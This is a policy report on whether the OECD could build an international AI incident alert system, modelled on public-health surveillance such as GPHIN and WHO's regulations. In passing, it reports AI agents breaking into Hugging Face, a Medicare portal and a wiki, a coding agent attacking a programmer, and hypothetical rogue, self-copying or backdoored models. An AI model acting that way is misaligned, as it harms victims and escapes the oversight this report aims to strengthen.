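An event leads directly to "escalate" if it meets the third criterion, or if it reaches severity level four or five and spreads across borders. A near miss with wider implications leads to "alert", as does a less severe event that matters across borders. All other events lead to "discard".

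| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised deepfakes | Escalate | Assessed together, the cases are severe |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Assessed together, the cases are severe |
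| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | A sign of wider risk without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-made fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible effects |
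| A pro-Russian network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible effects |

The scheme worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause. The Hugging Face breach happened after the study's cut-off, but it would probably have gone straight to "escalate" because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The breach fell below California's threshold, so the choice of trigger can matter more than the deadline.

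The result for the ricin plot is more worrying, because officials investigating a possible weapon will often not know at first whether AI played a part. If they must discard a case because they haven't confirmed this, they will lose the time when a warning is most useful. The first criterion allows for different levels of confidence, so a better rule might be to send an unconfirmed case to "alert" when the possible harm is extreme.

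The test has important limits because the people who designed the scheme also chose the incidents and decided how each criterion applied. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider group. The two results that depended on grouping cases, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, relied heavily on judgement. Neither reached level four in any single category on the numerical severity scale, but both came out as "escalate" because Gomez and colleagues judged the combined harm to be severe.

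The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, since none of the ten cases was routine. A stronger test would give a random sample of AIM's records to several independent teams and compare their answers. AIM was adding about 29 records a day in late 2026. If 5% of them met the threshold, governments would receive about ten notices a week, which might be enough for some to stop reading them.

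### Four ways to miss an incident

From the ten cases and their reading of current laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause under-detection.

In the first pattern, a law requires a report only after confirmed harm, even when the danger arises well before it. A developer may see that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon but be unable to find out whether that person built one. California's category for deceptive models is the only current trigger Gomez and colleagues found that clearly does not require harm. This is probably the most damaging of the four patterns for international alerts, because it delays a warning until prevention has failed.

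The second pattern is to judge every incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might count as a moderate harm, even though millions of them together could be a severe one. EU rules already require banks to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. The OECD's form could support the same approach because it records the system and the type of harm in a standard way, but someone would still have to look for related incidents.

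The third pattern is legal thresholds that nobody can apply in practice. The AI Act covers violations of fundamental rights, but a developer would first have to work out which obligations apply and what a violation would look like in its own data. California's highest threshold (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) is easy to understand but leaves out a great deal. The EU's banking rules fall between these two, with measurable limits such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or effects in two member states.

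The fourth pattern is to treat a continuous problem as a single event. OpenAI has reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, and signs of suicidal planning or intent in about 0.15%. That harm has no starting date and constantly crosses borders, so a simple rule would trigger an alert either every day or never.

Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal level of a problem and escalating only when its rate, severity or spread changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud. This would suit alerts well, because other governments can act on a sudden rise after a software update, whereas a steady rate calls for ordinary policy. But developers hold most of the data and define the problem differently, so they would first need common definitions, which the OECD is good at producing.

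But more data from developers would not be enough. Gomez and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, which perfect information from every AI company would not have revealed. An alert system would therefore need both compulsory reports and outside sources such as AIM.

### Why the HAIP reporting framework doesn't fill the gap

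Since February 2025, AI developers have used the HAIP reporting framework to tell the OECD how they assess risks, secure their models and manage incidents, but not to report incidents as they happen. The framework is a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to agree on how developers of advanced AI should behave. The OECD publishes the developers' answers.

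In the OECD questionnaire, a company could describe in detail its procedure for reporting a breach to the authorities without revealing that it had just had one. Companies fill in the questionnaire on a regular schedule, not in response to an event, and nobody at the OECD is waiting to forward an urgent answer. Version 2.0 is still a questionnaire about company practices, so it does not notify anyone of events either.

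Developers' answers to the questionnaire could still help governments prepare. If a developer has publicly promised to tell affected organisations about a breach within a certain time, officials can hold it to that promise. They could also use the questionnaire to ask each developer which authorities it would call first and who answers its emergency line at night.

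## Has a news monitor ever become part of an international alert system?

Yes, this has happened in public health. From the late 1990s, the Canadian government's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) scanned the world's news for outbreaks and sent its findings to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO could then ask the country concerned what was happening and warn other countries. GPHIN worked from news reports, as the OECD's incident monitor (AIM) does, but the alert system did not rely on software alone. Analysts read the articles, WHO followed them up, and since 2007 governments have been legally required to answer WHO's questions.

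### From 7,000 articles a day to one email a week

In 1994, people around the world learned from television that pneumonic plague had broken out in Surat, India. Ronald St. John, a Canadian health official, realised that online news could give WHO early warning of outbreaks. Canada's health ministry and WHO began a prototype in 1997, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021). The prototype covered news in English and French. GPHIN later expanded to nine languages and began monitoring for chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers as well as disease.

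By 2021, GPHIN's software was collecting about 7,000 articles a day and discarding half of them. Analysts reviewed the rest, added 1,000 to 1,500 to a database for subscribers, and normally chose five to ten for a daily report to Canadian officials. Much more rarely, they sent what GPHIN calls an alert, an email linking to a single article. Each alert went to almost 1,000 people, more than half of them outside Canada.

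In most years of the 2010s, GPHIN sent between 21 and 90 of these emails. At 7,000 articles a day, that is one email for every 28,000 to 120,000 articles. AIM produces about 29 records a day, far too many for any government to treat each one as urgent.

GPHIN's small staff consisted of 11 analysts, a senior epidemiologist and a manager, and cost about C$2.7 million in 2020–21. *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance* describes GPHIN's coverage as round the clock, but by 2021 that was true only of the software. The analysts worked from 6 a.m. to midnight on weekdays and from 2 p.m. to midnight on Sundays, which is 100 of the week's 168 hours. None worked on Saturdays, so news that broke then had to wait until Sunday afternoon for an analyst.

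HealthMap, a system that Boston Children's Hospital launched in 2006, is closer to AIM because software does nearly all the work. In its early years it produced about 134 alerts a day (Keller, Blench and colleagues, 2009, *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*), but one person still scanned all of them daily. The software also separated breaking news from general warnings, follow-ups and background, and by default it displayed only the breaking news. The OECD could adopt both the daily human scan and the automatic sorting at little expense.

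### How many outbreaks did GPHIN find first?

The best figure comes from an early WHO check reported by Keller and colleagues. GPHIN was the first to detect 56% (about 324) of 578 outbreaks between July 1998 and August 2001 that WHO later verified. The outbreaks were in 132 countries, although GPHIN monitored mostly English-language news at the time.

This impressive record doesn't show how often GPHIN was wrong, because the 578 include only outbreaks that turned out to be real. Governments also had to report just three diseases in those years, so GPHIN had little competition from official channels. And Keller and colleagues include people who built and ran GPHIN and similar systems. They make the broader claim that informal sources are the first to identify "almost all" major outbreaks that WHO investigates.

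Nobody has a comparable figure for AIM. Once the EU's AI Office has received incident reports for a year or two, someone could produce one by checking how many of the reported incidents AIM had recorded first, how many it recorded later, and how many it missed.

### SARS and the change in the law

GPHIN's best-known success also shows that a correct signal can achieve little on its own. On 27 November 2002, it picked up news of an unusual respiratory illness, later identified as SARS, in Guangdong, in southern China, and informed WHO and Canadian officials. WHO declared the outbreak in March 2003, more than three months later. Keller and colleagues found that from then on, GPHIN's case counts were two to three days ahead of WHO's official ones.

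Part of the problem was that the International Health Regulations of 1969, the treaty then in force, required states to notify WHO only of cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO could act only on official information. WHO evidently still looked into GPHIN's signals, since it verified hundreds of outbreaks that GPHIN had found first, but it had no right to an answer from the states it asked.

SARS persuaded governments to finish a revision of the regulations that had already taken a decade. They agreed on the new text in 2005, and it came into force in 2007. Three articles of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) turned news reports into something WHO could use:

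- **Article 6** requires a state to notify WHO of any event that may be an international emergency, within 24 hours of assessing it.
- **Article 9** lets WHO take account of reports from other sources, such as the press. Before acting on them, WHO must consult the state concerned and try to verify them.
- **Article 10** requires that state to give at least a first reply, and the information it has, within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's offer to work together, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk is great enough.

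A state has up to 48 hours to assess an event, and the 24 hours in Article 6 start only after that assessment, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). A government can therefore take three days without breaking the rules. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 kept the 24-hour limit.

The regulations also set a threshold for escalating events. Apart from a few diseases that always qualify, an event must meet at least two of four conditions: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Only the first condition concerns harm so far. An equivalent test for AI would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which was both unusual and capable of spreading, even though it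 fell below California's threshold.

### Which links does AIM have?

| Link in the chain | Public health | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and filter the news | GPHIN's software, and later WHO's | Yes |
| Judge which reports matter | GPHIN's analysts | Software only |
| Send them to someone who will follow up | Emails to WHO and national health officials | No, records go into a public database |
| Ask the government concerned | WHO, under Articles 9 and 10 | No |
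| Get an answer | The state, within 24 hours | No |
| Warn all governments | WHO, through a secure website for national contact points | No |

The OECD would need only its members' agreement to pay in order to hire analysts and send emails. The last three links are harder because they depend on obligations between states.

A health ministry can usually answer WHO's questions from its own hospitals and laboratories, but most governments would have to ask an AI agent's developer about an incident. The EU's AI Office can demand answers from developers. A government without that power could reply within 24 hours but have no useful information to give. An AI version of Article 10 would therefore need national laws that oblige companies to answer just as quickly.

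### The year the alerts stopped

GPHIN sent 887 alerts in 2009, mostly about the H1N1 influenza pandemic, and 198 in 2013, when another strain of influenza appeared. It sent one in 2019, in May. It sent two in 2020, in August and November, and none about COVID-19.

Canada's health minister ordered an independent review in November 2020. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021) concludes that someone had clearly given a direction to pause the alerts, but the reviewers saw no document showing who gave it, when or why. Managers had also moved the power to approve an alert up and down the hierarchy at least once. The reviewers found three recent cases in which analysts had proposed an alert and managers had not sent it. The explanation in one case was that new information contradicted the signal, and in another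 that local health authorities had already reported on the event, but the third case had no explanation.

Confusion about the word "alert" made matters worse. Under WHO guidance from 2014, an alert concerns an event that someone has verified, assessed for risk and found to need action. GPHIN's emails were only partly verified, so WHO would call them signals. Some senior officials worried that foreign readers would take the emails for the Canadian government's official position, and some managers in charge of GPHIN couldn't explain who the emails were for.

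The worry was reasonable, since the emails came from a government agency. Foreign subscribers also didn't receive the daily report, so GPHIN didn't tell them directly when an alert turned out to be false. But the right remedy was to label the emails honestly and send corrections rather than stop sending them. GPHIN adopted written rules only in autumn 2020. Under these rules, analysts discuss a signal with the epidemiologist, check it against the criteria in the International Health Regulations, and get approval from a director.

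GPHIN had also deteriorated in less visible ways. Its technical adviser left in 2017, and the agency did not replace them. Engineers made hundreds of repairs to the software after autumn 2018, but the agency had not installed them on the working system by the time of the final report. The reviewers also found weak links between GPHIN and the people who assessed risk for the agency, so GPHIN could pick up a good signal that never reached them. One of the reviewers' 36 recommendations was that early warning signals should remain a core function of GPHIN.

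An AI monitor with the power to send signals would face the same pressures. Most of its signals would embarrass somebody, and officials could quietly require approval from higher and higher levels until no signals went out. If the monitor published its rule for sending signals and a count of those sent and withheld, the public could see such a pause within weeks.

### How news of the Wuhan outbreak reached WHO

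GPHIN's silence did less damage than it might have because other systems were also monitoring disease reports. ProMED, an email service started in 1994, has about 80,000 subscribers. Its moderators, experts in human, animal and plant disease, select and comment on reports from the press, officials and local observers. WHO's own platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), began in 2017 and got about a fifth of its input from GPHIN.

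| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends urgent notices to hospitals about an unexplained pneumonia, and the notices leak online |
| 30 December, 10.30 p.m. in Ottawa | A GPHIN analyst finds news of the outbreak |
| 30 December, 11.59 p.m. | Time stamp on ProMED's post |
| 31 December | WHO's office in China finds a public statement by the commission; EIOS picks up ProMED's post |
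| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | Chinese officials provide it |
| 5 January | WHO notifies all member states |
| 20 January | China confirms that the disease passes between people |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |

The details of the leak come from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, and most of the later dates come from WHO's (2020) timeline. WHO corrected its first account. The newspaper Dawn, citing AFP, reported that in the new chronology WHO credited its own office in China, not the Chinese government, with raising the alarm.

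ProMED-mail's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) was a machine translation of a Chinese news report, published under a heading that marked it as a request for information. This format suits an early signal because editors can alert readers to a possible problem without vouching for the report, and ask anyone who knows more to reply.

The news monitors were about as fast as anyone could expect. The Canadian reviewers found no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak earlier. Most of the delay came after detection. According to WHO's timeline, China sent no information until two days after the first request, although Article 10 allows 24 hours for a reply. Notifying all governments took two more days, so about five days passed between the news and the notice.

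Deciding whether to declare an emergency took longer. On 22 and 23 January, the committee of experts that advises WHO was evenly split. Some members thought there was too little information for a yes-or-no decision with no intermediate level of warning. A scheme for AI should have an intermediate level from the start, as the one by Gomez and colleagues does with its separate "alert" and "escalate" verdicts.

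The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, described "two worlds", one of digital tools that spread information almost instantly and the other of WHO's slow, deliberate legal procedures for confidentiality and verification. The panel wanted both detection and verification to become almost instant. It also called February 2020 a "lost month", because most governments did little even after WHO had declared an emergency.

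Faster software would therefore help AIM only if somebody were ready to verify its results. The health system has not fully solved this problem either. In May 2026, the Independent Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* still found the monitoring of pandemic threats too fragmented, with many gaps.

### Does an AI failure leave patients?

An outbreak is hard to hide for long because sick people go to doctors, and doctors talk to colleagues. In Wuhan, no single organisation controlled all the evidence, and medical workers were discussing the cases in online chat groups on the day the official notices leaked.

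Some AI incidents are like this. Victims of deepfake scams go to the police, and passers-by film driverless cars that block a road. AIM already finds many such cases, and an analyst who read its records each morning could pick out the few that other countries need to know about.

But an AI agent that misbehaves inside a company's systems leaves traces in logs that only the company can read. Even an attack on an outsider may go unnoticed for weeks, as the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal did. During those weeks, even the best analysts would have had no article to read, and a body with WHO's powers would have had no reason to ask Australia anything.

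Disease outbreaks and AI incidents also often go unreported for different reasons. Keller and colleagues note that governments may delay reports of disease because they fear for trade and tourism, or because their health services are too weak to detect it. News reports get around both obstacles. With AI, a company is more likely to be the one staying silent, and its government may know no more than the public.

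AI incidents are also harder to confirm than disease outbreaks. Researchers published a draft of the new coronavirus's genetic sequence within two weeks of the first news reports, and WHO published a test protocol on 13 January. Laboratories anywhere could then test their own patients for the virus without relying on what China told them. A government that suspects an AI agent has accessed its computers often depends on the developer for the equivalent evidence.

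Thailand confirmed the first COVID-19 case outside China on 13 January, eight days after WHO's notice, so governments had at least some time to prepare. A faulty update to an AI product may reach every country on the same day, and a five-day chain would be too slow to help. The chain would work better for slower dangers, such as a weakness that attackers exploit over several weeks or a group of AI agents that moves from one company to the next.

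GPHIN's history gives some support for starting with a monitor and adding the rest of an alert system later. It ran for about ten years before WHO gained the legal right to use its signals, and the Canadian reviewers credit its work during SARS with helping to change the rules. Governments could see from real cases what they had learned too late. AIM's records could show them the same about AI, as long as nobody assumes that nothing has happened when there are no records.

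ProMED may be a better model than GPHIN for incidents that never reach the press. The first outsiders to notice a rogue agent are often its victims or independent researchers, as with Hugging Face and the German wiki. A moderated service could let them post an unconfirmed observation and ask whether anyone else had seen the same thing. The planned open submissions could become such a service if the OECD employed moderators. Hugging Face could have used it to ask about its attacker, but Services Australia hadn't noticed its intruder and so couldn't have reported it.

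## Can the OECD reach the states that matter?

The OECD can reach only some of the states that matter. Its 38 members include the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, but not China, the other main centre of AI development. GPAI adds eight countries, but China is not among them. By contrast, WHO can warn almost any government because the International Health Regulations bind nearly every country.

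### Who belongs to what

Most OECD members are in Europe, with fewer in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa are "Key Partners", according to the OECD's *Members and partners*. They join policy discussions and supply statistics, but only members have ambassadors on the Council.

Joining the OECD takes years. The OECD took the first step in accession talks with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania in January 2022. Four years later, Romania had 21 of the 25 committee approvals it needs, according to Dumitrescu's *Romania obtains 21st approval for OECD accession out of 25 necessary* (2026). Indonesia and Thailand are also candidates, but China is not. Experts quoted in CNA's *Southeast Asia’s OECD hopefuls* (2026) think countries like Indonesia and Thailand want credibility with investors and a way to lock in reforms at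 home.

GPAI is easier to join. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 member countries, including eight from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. A new member must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", be able to nominate experts and pay €20,000 a year. Every existing member must agree. Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, eight months after adhering to the principles, so entry can be quick when no member objects.

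The list of countries that adhere to the principles is slightly different again. In December 2023 it included all 38 OECD members and eight others: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine (OECD, 2024). Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts Saudi Arabia as one of ten non-members, while the OECD still gave a total of 47 adherents in January 2026. These figures are consistent if the OECD counts the EU as an adherent and had not yet added Saudi Arabia to its total.

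| | OECD | GPAI | AI Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Founding member | Adheres |
| China | Key Partner | No | No |
| India | Key Partner | Founding member | Not on the December 2023 list |
| Brazil | Key Partner and candidate | Member | Adheres |
| Singapore | No | Founding member | Adheres |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Since February 2026 | Since June 2025 |
| Other Gulf states | No | No | Not on the December 2023 list |

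Adhering to the OECD's AI principles would do little for an alert system anyway. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains them, is a political commitment without legal force. Under its passage on international cooperation, governments should share knowledge, develop technical standards and collect comparable statistics, but they are not asked to warn one another. China has accepted much of the same content as a member of the G20, which in June 2019 welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

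The OECD has a stronger instrument, a Decision of its Council, which binds every member that does not abstain when the Council adopts it. A Decision on AI alerts could therefore oblige up to 38 countries to notify one another, but it would not bind non-members such as India or Singapore. An international agreement negotiated at the OECD would suit a wider group better, because it would bind whoever became a party to it.

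### China's own organisation

China launched an alternative in July 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Oman, one of the Gulf states outside GPAI, also signed, as Times of Oman's *Oman signs agreement to become founding member of Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026) reports. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). That makes at least 36 signatories.

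China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). PolicyCN calls it the first intergovernmental AI body open to all sovereign states, and contrasts it with an American approach centred on export controls (*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*).

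China now has little reason to apply to GPAI, where it would be a latecomer and any one of 46 countries could block its application. But Brazil and Serbia belong to GPAI and also signed China's WAICO agreement, so either could help arrange contacts between the two bodies. The overlap also means GPAI could not assume that information it gave its members would be kept from WAICO.

### Will the United States stay?

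The United States is still in both the OECD and GPAI, though it is leaving many other international bodies. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop taking part in and funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reported another withdrawal in late September.

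US funding for the OECD is less certain than US membership. According to the Center for Global Development, the administration asked Congress for about $1 billion in core funding for 25 international organisations in fiscal 2026, compared with $4 billion budgeted for 74 organisations in 2024. The administration said it might add more organisations later. A government making cuts this large may stay in the OECD but refuse to pay for a new service with staff on duty at night.

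American critics have wanted to go further. The Cato Institute's *Could America Leave OECD*, an opinion piece from early in Trump's second term, compares the organisation to "a left-wing think tank" and doubts that Trump will want to fund it. By October 2026, however, two former advisers were arguing in El Financiero's *Hay que recuperar la OCDE, no abandonarla* that the United States should stay in the OECD and reform it to strengthen economic security and compete with China. If that view prevailed, American membership would be safer, but Chinese cooperation would be even less likely.

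A dispute over tax suggests that the United States is more likely to stay involved in OECD agreements when they build on American rules. The Trump administration objected to a global minimum tax on large companies that the OECD had brokered, and the two sides settled on an arrangement that leaves American companies under an existing American system. IGCC's *Why a Populist Trump Administration Struck a Side Deal with the OECD*, from a research institute at the University of California, argues that the deal was possible because the OECD had based its global rules on that American system. Agreements on bribery and illicit finance won American support in the same way. The United States would probably be more willing to support an AI alert scheme if it used message formats and security channels that American agencies already know.

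### Where the developers are

The table below lists countries with well-known AI developers and shows which would belong to an alert system limited to either group's members. The developers are examples and differ greatly in size and ability.

| Country | Developers | In the OECD | In GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | Yes | Yes |
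| France | Mistral | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Naver, LG | Yes | Yes |
| India | Sarvam AI | No | Yes |
| Singapore | AI Singapore | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | No | Yes |
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute, G42 | No | No |
| Russia | Sber, Yandex | No | No |

The OECD includes five of these eleven countries, and GPAI includes eight. Counting countries understates the American share, since American firms receive 75% of the world's AI venture capital by deal value, according to Digital Watch's transcript of Cormann's speech in India. It also understates the gap left by China's absence, because China has more developers near the frontier than any other country except the United States.

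Most of the people who could be harmed live outside the OECD and GPAI. OECD countries have about a sixth of the world's population, and GPAI's members have nearly two-fifths, mostly because of India. 147 of the UN's 193 member states are outside GPAI. Four of them (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania) would probably hear of an alert through the EU, which takes part in GPAI and has its own alert procedures. Kenya, Vietnam and Indonesia have no such route.

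The best-documented break-ins of 2026 all happened within the OECD. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Australian Medicare portal and a German wiki, and an OECD-only alert system could have covered all three. But Australia and the United States already belonged to both the OECD and GPAI, and this did not shorten OpenAI's delay in telling Australia, because shared membership doesn't help if neither government knows about an incident.

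Nor do these cases prove that incidents outside the OECD are rare, because those are less likely to reach the press.

### When an incident crosses the boundary

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computers. Suppose a popular Chinese model contains a flaw that makes it leak passwords when it reads a certain phrase. Hospitals in Canada and banks in Brazil might be running copies. The developer can't switch off or repair those copies, and may not know they exist.

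OECD or GPAI members could handle much of this emergency without China. A Canadian hospital or security firm could discover the flaw, and Canada could tell the others which model to stop using and which phrase to block. Since the weights are public, engineers in any country could repeat the test. In this respect an open-weight model is easier to deal with than a closed one, which only the developer can inspect.

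Without China, the other countries would miss the earliest warning. Chinese users may encounter the flaw first, and the developer may have noticed it in testing. The developer also knows which other models it trained on the same data. If a chatbot or agent runs on servers in China, its logs would be there too, and foreign governments would have almost nothing to examine.

An incident that starts in a GPAI country can also harm countries outside the group. An American company's AI agent could break into the computers of a hospital in Vietnam or a ministry in Kenya. Even if the company told the American government, an arrangement limited to GPAI would not require anyone to warn Vietnam or Kenya. The simplest remedy is for GPAI's members, without admitting new ones, to agree to notify any state that an incident may affect, as parties to the nuclear accident convention have done.

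In some incidents, the suspected attacker is a country outside the group. Hackers linked to China, for example, used Claude Code, a tool made by the American company Anthropic, for espionage. Nobody would expect China to send an alert about that, and the United States would not have wanted to tell Beijing what it knew about the attackers. Chinese membership would therefore be of little use in espionage cases, but it would matter for accidents, where both governments may want the damage to stop.

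### A smaller group, or one with China in it?

Supporters of a smaller group argue that an early warning may describe an unrepaired weakness or a method by which a model helps to make a pathogen. Officials who distrust even one recipient will wait until the weakness is fixed, or remove the details that make the warning useful. Governments in a smaller group can sign confidentiality agreements that their courts will enforce, as the EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to do with countries outside the EU. Their security teams have often worked together for years. They can also start soon, whereas talks that include both Washington and Beijing might last a decade and produce only a promise to consult. Many leading developers are American, so a system that the United States trusts would receive reports of more incidents than a universal one that the United States ignored.

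Those who want China included reply that an alert system adds most between countries that lack other ways to talk, and that countries which trust each other already have them. Western governments learned of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 from radiation detectors in Sweden, because the Soviet Union had not told them. Five months later, the Soviet Union and the United States both signed the convention on early notification, while each had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other. A convention among Western allies would have left out the country whose silence had caused the problem. By the same argument, if a Chinese developer lost control of an AI system that could copy itself across the internet, containment would become harder with every hour that only China knew.

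A second danger of leaving China out is that it could mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent, with nobody directing it, gets into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might well think the American government was behind it. A prompt message through a channel that both sides had already tested could prevent a dangerous reaction, but an alert shared only among American allies could not.

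Both arguments are sound, but they concern different messages. The first is about technical details that could help an attacker. The second is mostly about a few basic facts: that an accident has happened, that it is the sender's own, which systems are at risk and whom to call. A government can send the basic facts widely and the details to a short list, much as computer security teams already mark who may read a message. This would suit the OECD's members better than using a single list for both.

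But splitting the message doesn't get China to send alerts, which is harder than getting it to receive them. The OECD can't require a non-member to send alerts. China would have to commit to that in a separate agreement, and would presumably want the same commitment from the United States.

### How the OECD's tax work grew beyond its members

The OECD has brought non-members into its work before, most successfully on tax, where two of its bodies include China. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes has more than 170 members, which help one another find money hidden abroad. The Inclusive Framework on Base Erosion and Profit Shifting has more than 140, and tries to stop companies from moving profits to low-tax places.

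At first, jurisdictions agreed to share tax information largely because of pressure. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders met in London and said they were ready to use sanctions against tax havens. On the same day, the OECD published a list that sorted jurisdictions by their willingness to share tax information. Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay were in the worst category because they had not committed to the international standard. All four committed to it within a week. Costa Rica joined the OECD in 2021.

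The pressure had limits even then. China objected to any listing of Hong Kong and Macau, and the OECD referred to them only in a footnote that did not name them.

Equal standing made it easier for countries to stay. Later in 2009, the OECD and its partners reorganised the Global Forum so that non-members of the OECD took part on the same terms as members. Each Forum member now undergoes peer review, so a small island state can judge a large economy as well as the reverse. The Inclusive Framework, set up in 2016, applied the same principle to countries willing to adopt a set of minimum standards. The OECD's profit-shifting project already had a category of "Associates" for non-members.

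The same OECD list of participants includes Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa in another tax body, the Forum on Tax Administration, where tax officials compare how they work. None of the three belongs to GPAI. The OECD therefore already works with governments that its AI work has not yet reached, but it deals with their finance ministries and tax offices, not the people who would answer an AI alert.

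Countries also benefited, because a government that shares information about foreigners' bank accounts can learn about its own citizens' accounts abroad and tax them. Weaker administrations get practical help too. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, but in May 2026 the OECD announced that the Global Forum was helping it prepare to exchange data on crypto-assets from 2027 (Bloomberg Tax, *OECD Announces Support for Kazakhstan’s Implementation of CARF for 2027 Exchanges*, 2026).

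Jurisdictions joined the OECD's Global Portal on Product Recalls without being threatened, and at least nine of the 47 are not OECD member countries. Joining takes an authority little extra work, because it would issue the recall notices anyway. The notices contain no secrets, and a recall usually embarrasses the manufacturer more than the ministry.

### Could AI alerts attract members in the same way?

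Blacklisting would be a poor tool for AI alerts. It worked on tax havens because they were small and depended on access to other countries' banks. China is neither small nor dependent in that way. A blacklist also requires evidence of bad behaviour. France would know if Switzerland refused its request about a bank account, but if a government conceals an AI incident, other countries may not know that it happened.

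Companies are easier to pressure than states. A Chinese company that offers Europeans one of the most capable models has the same duty as an American one to report serious incidents to the AI Office, whether or not China belongs to GPAI. Enforcement will be harder against a company that has no staff or assets in Europe and only lets people download its model. Still, the duty gives European governments a way to learn of some Chinese incidents without an agreement with Beijing.

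Equal standing would help the OECD reach countries such as Indonesia and Kenya. GPAI already treats its members as equals, but its entry rules are stricter than an alert system needs. To switch off a faulty program in its hospitals, a country needs a contact point, not AI experts or a record of promoting responsible AI. Since the merger with GPAI in 2024, the OECD has said it wants more developing and emerging economies to join. Meanwhile, it could let any government register a contact point and receive the basic version of each alert, with no fee and no vote.

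The strongest reason to join would be the warnings themselves. A country with no large AI developer would benefit most clearly, since it would receive many alerts and send few. The exchange would be more even for China, which would hear about American agents that might reach its networks but would have to tell others about its own. GPAI's members could share the technical details only with governments that also send alerts, as tax authorities do when they share data on condition of reciprocity. They should not put the same condition on the basic warning, because a hospital that wasn't warned could go on running a dangerous agent, which could then attack others from the hospital's systems.

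## Can the OECD run an operational service?

The OECD can host an operational service if governments want one. Its members have used the organisation to coordinate releases of emergency oil, to send confidential tax data abroad, and to oblige one another to warn of chemical accidents. Each arrangement went beyond ordinary committee work and needed its own decision by governments. The International Energy Agency, which coordinates the oil releases, also needed a treaty with new voting rules.

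### Consensus, peer review and legal acts

Most OECD work on AI ends in a publication that delegates have approved by consensus. Peer review moves at a similar pace, because officials from a few countries examine another member's policies and a committee discusses the draft before the OECD publishes it. The OECD can't fine a country that ignores the findings, so it relies on peer pressure, which is a reasonable way to improve a tax system over several years.

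The OECD Council can adopt a binding Decision or a non-binding Recommendation, and one text can contain both. In the *Decision-Recommendation of the Council concerning Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2023), some paragraphs begin with "decides" and others with "recommends".

Both kinds of act normally need the agreement of every member, so one government can block either. But members may abstain, so a willing group could create an AI alert service inside the OECD if the rest abstained.

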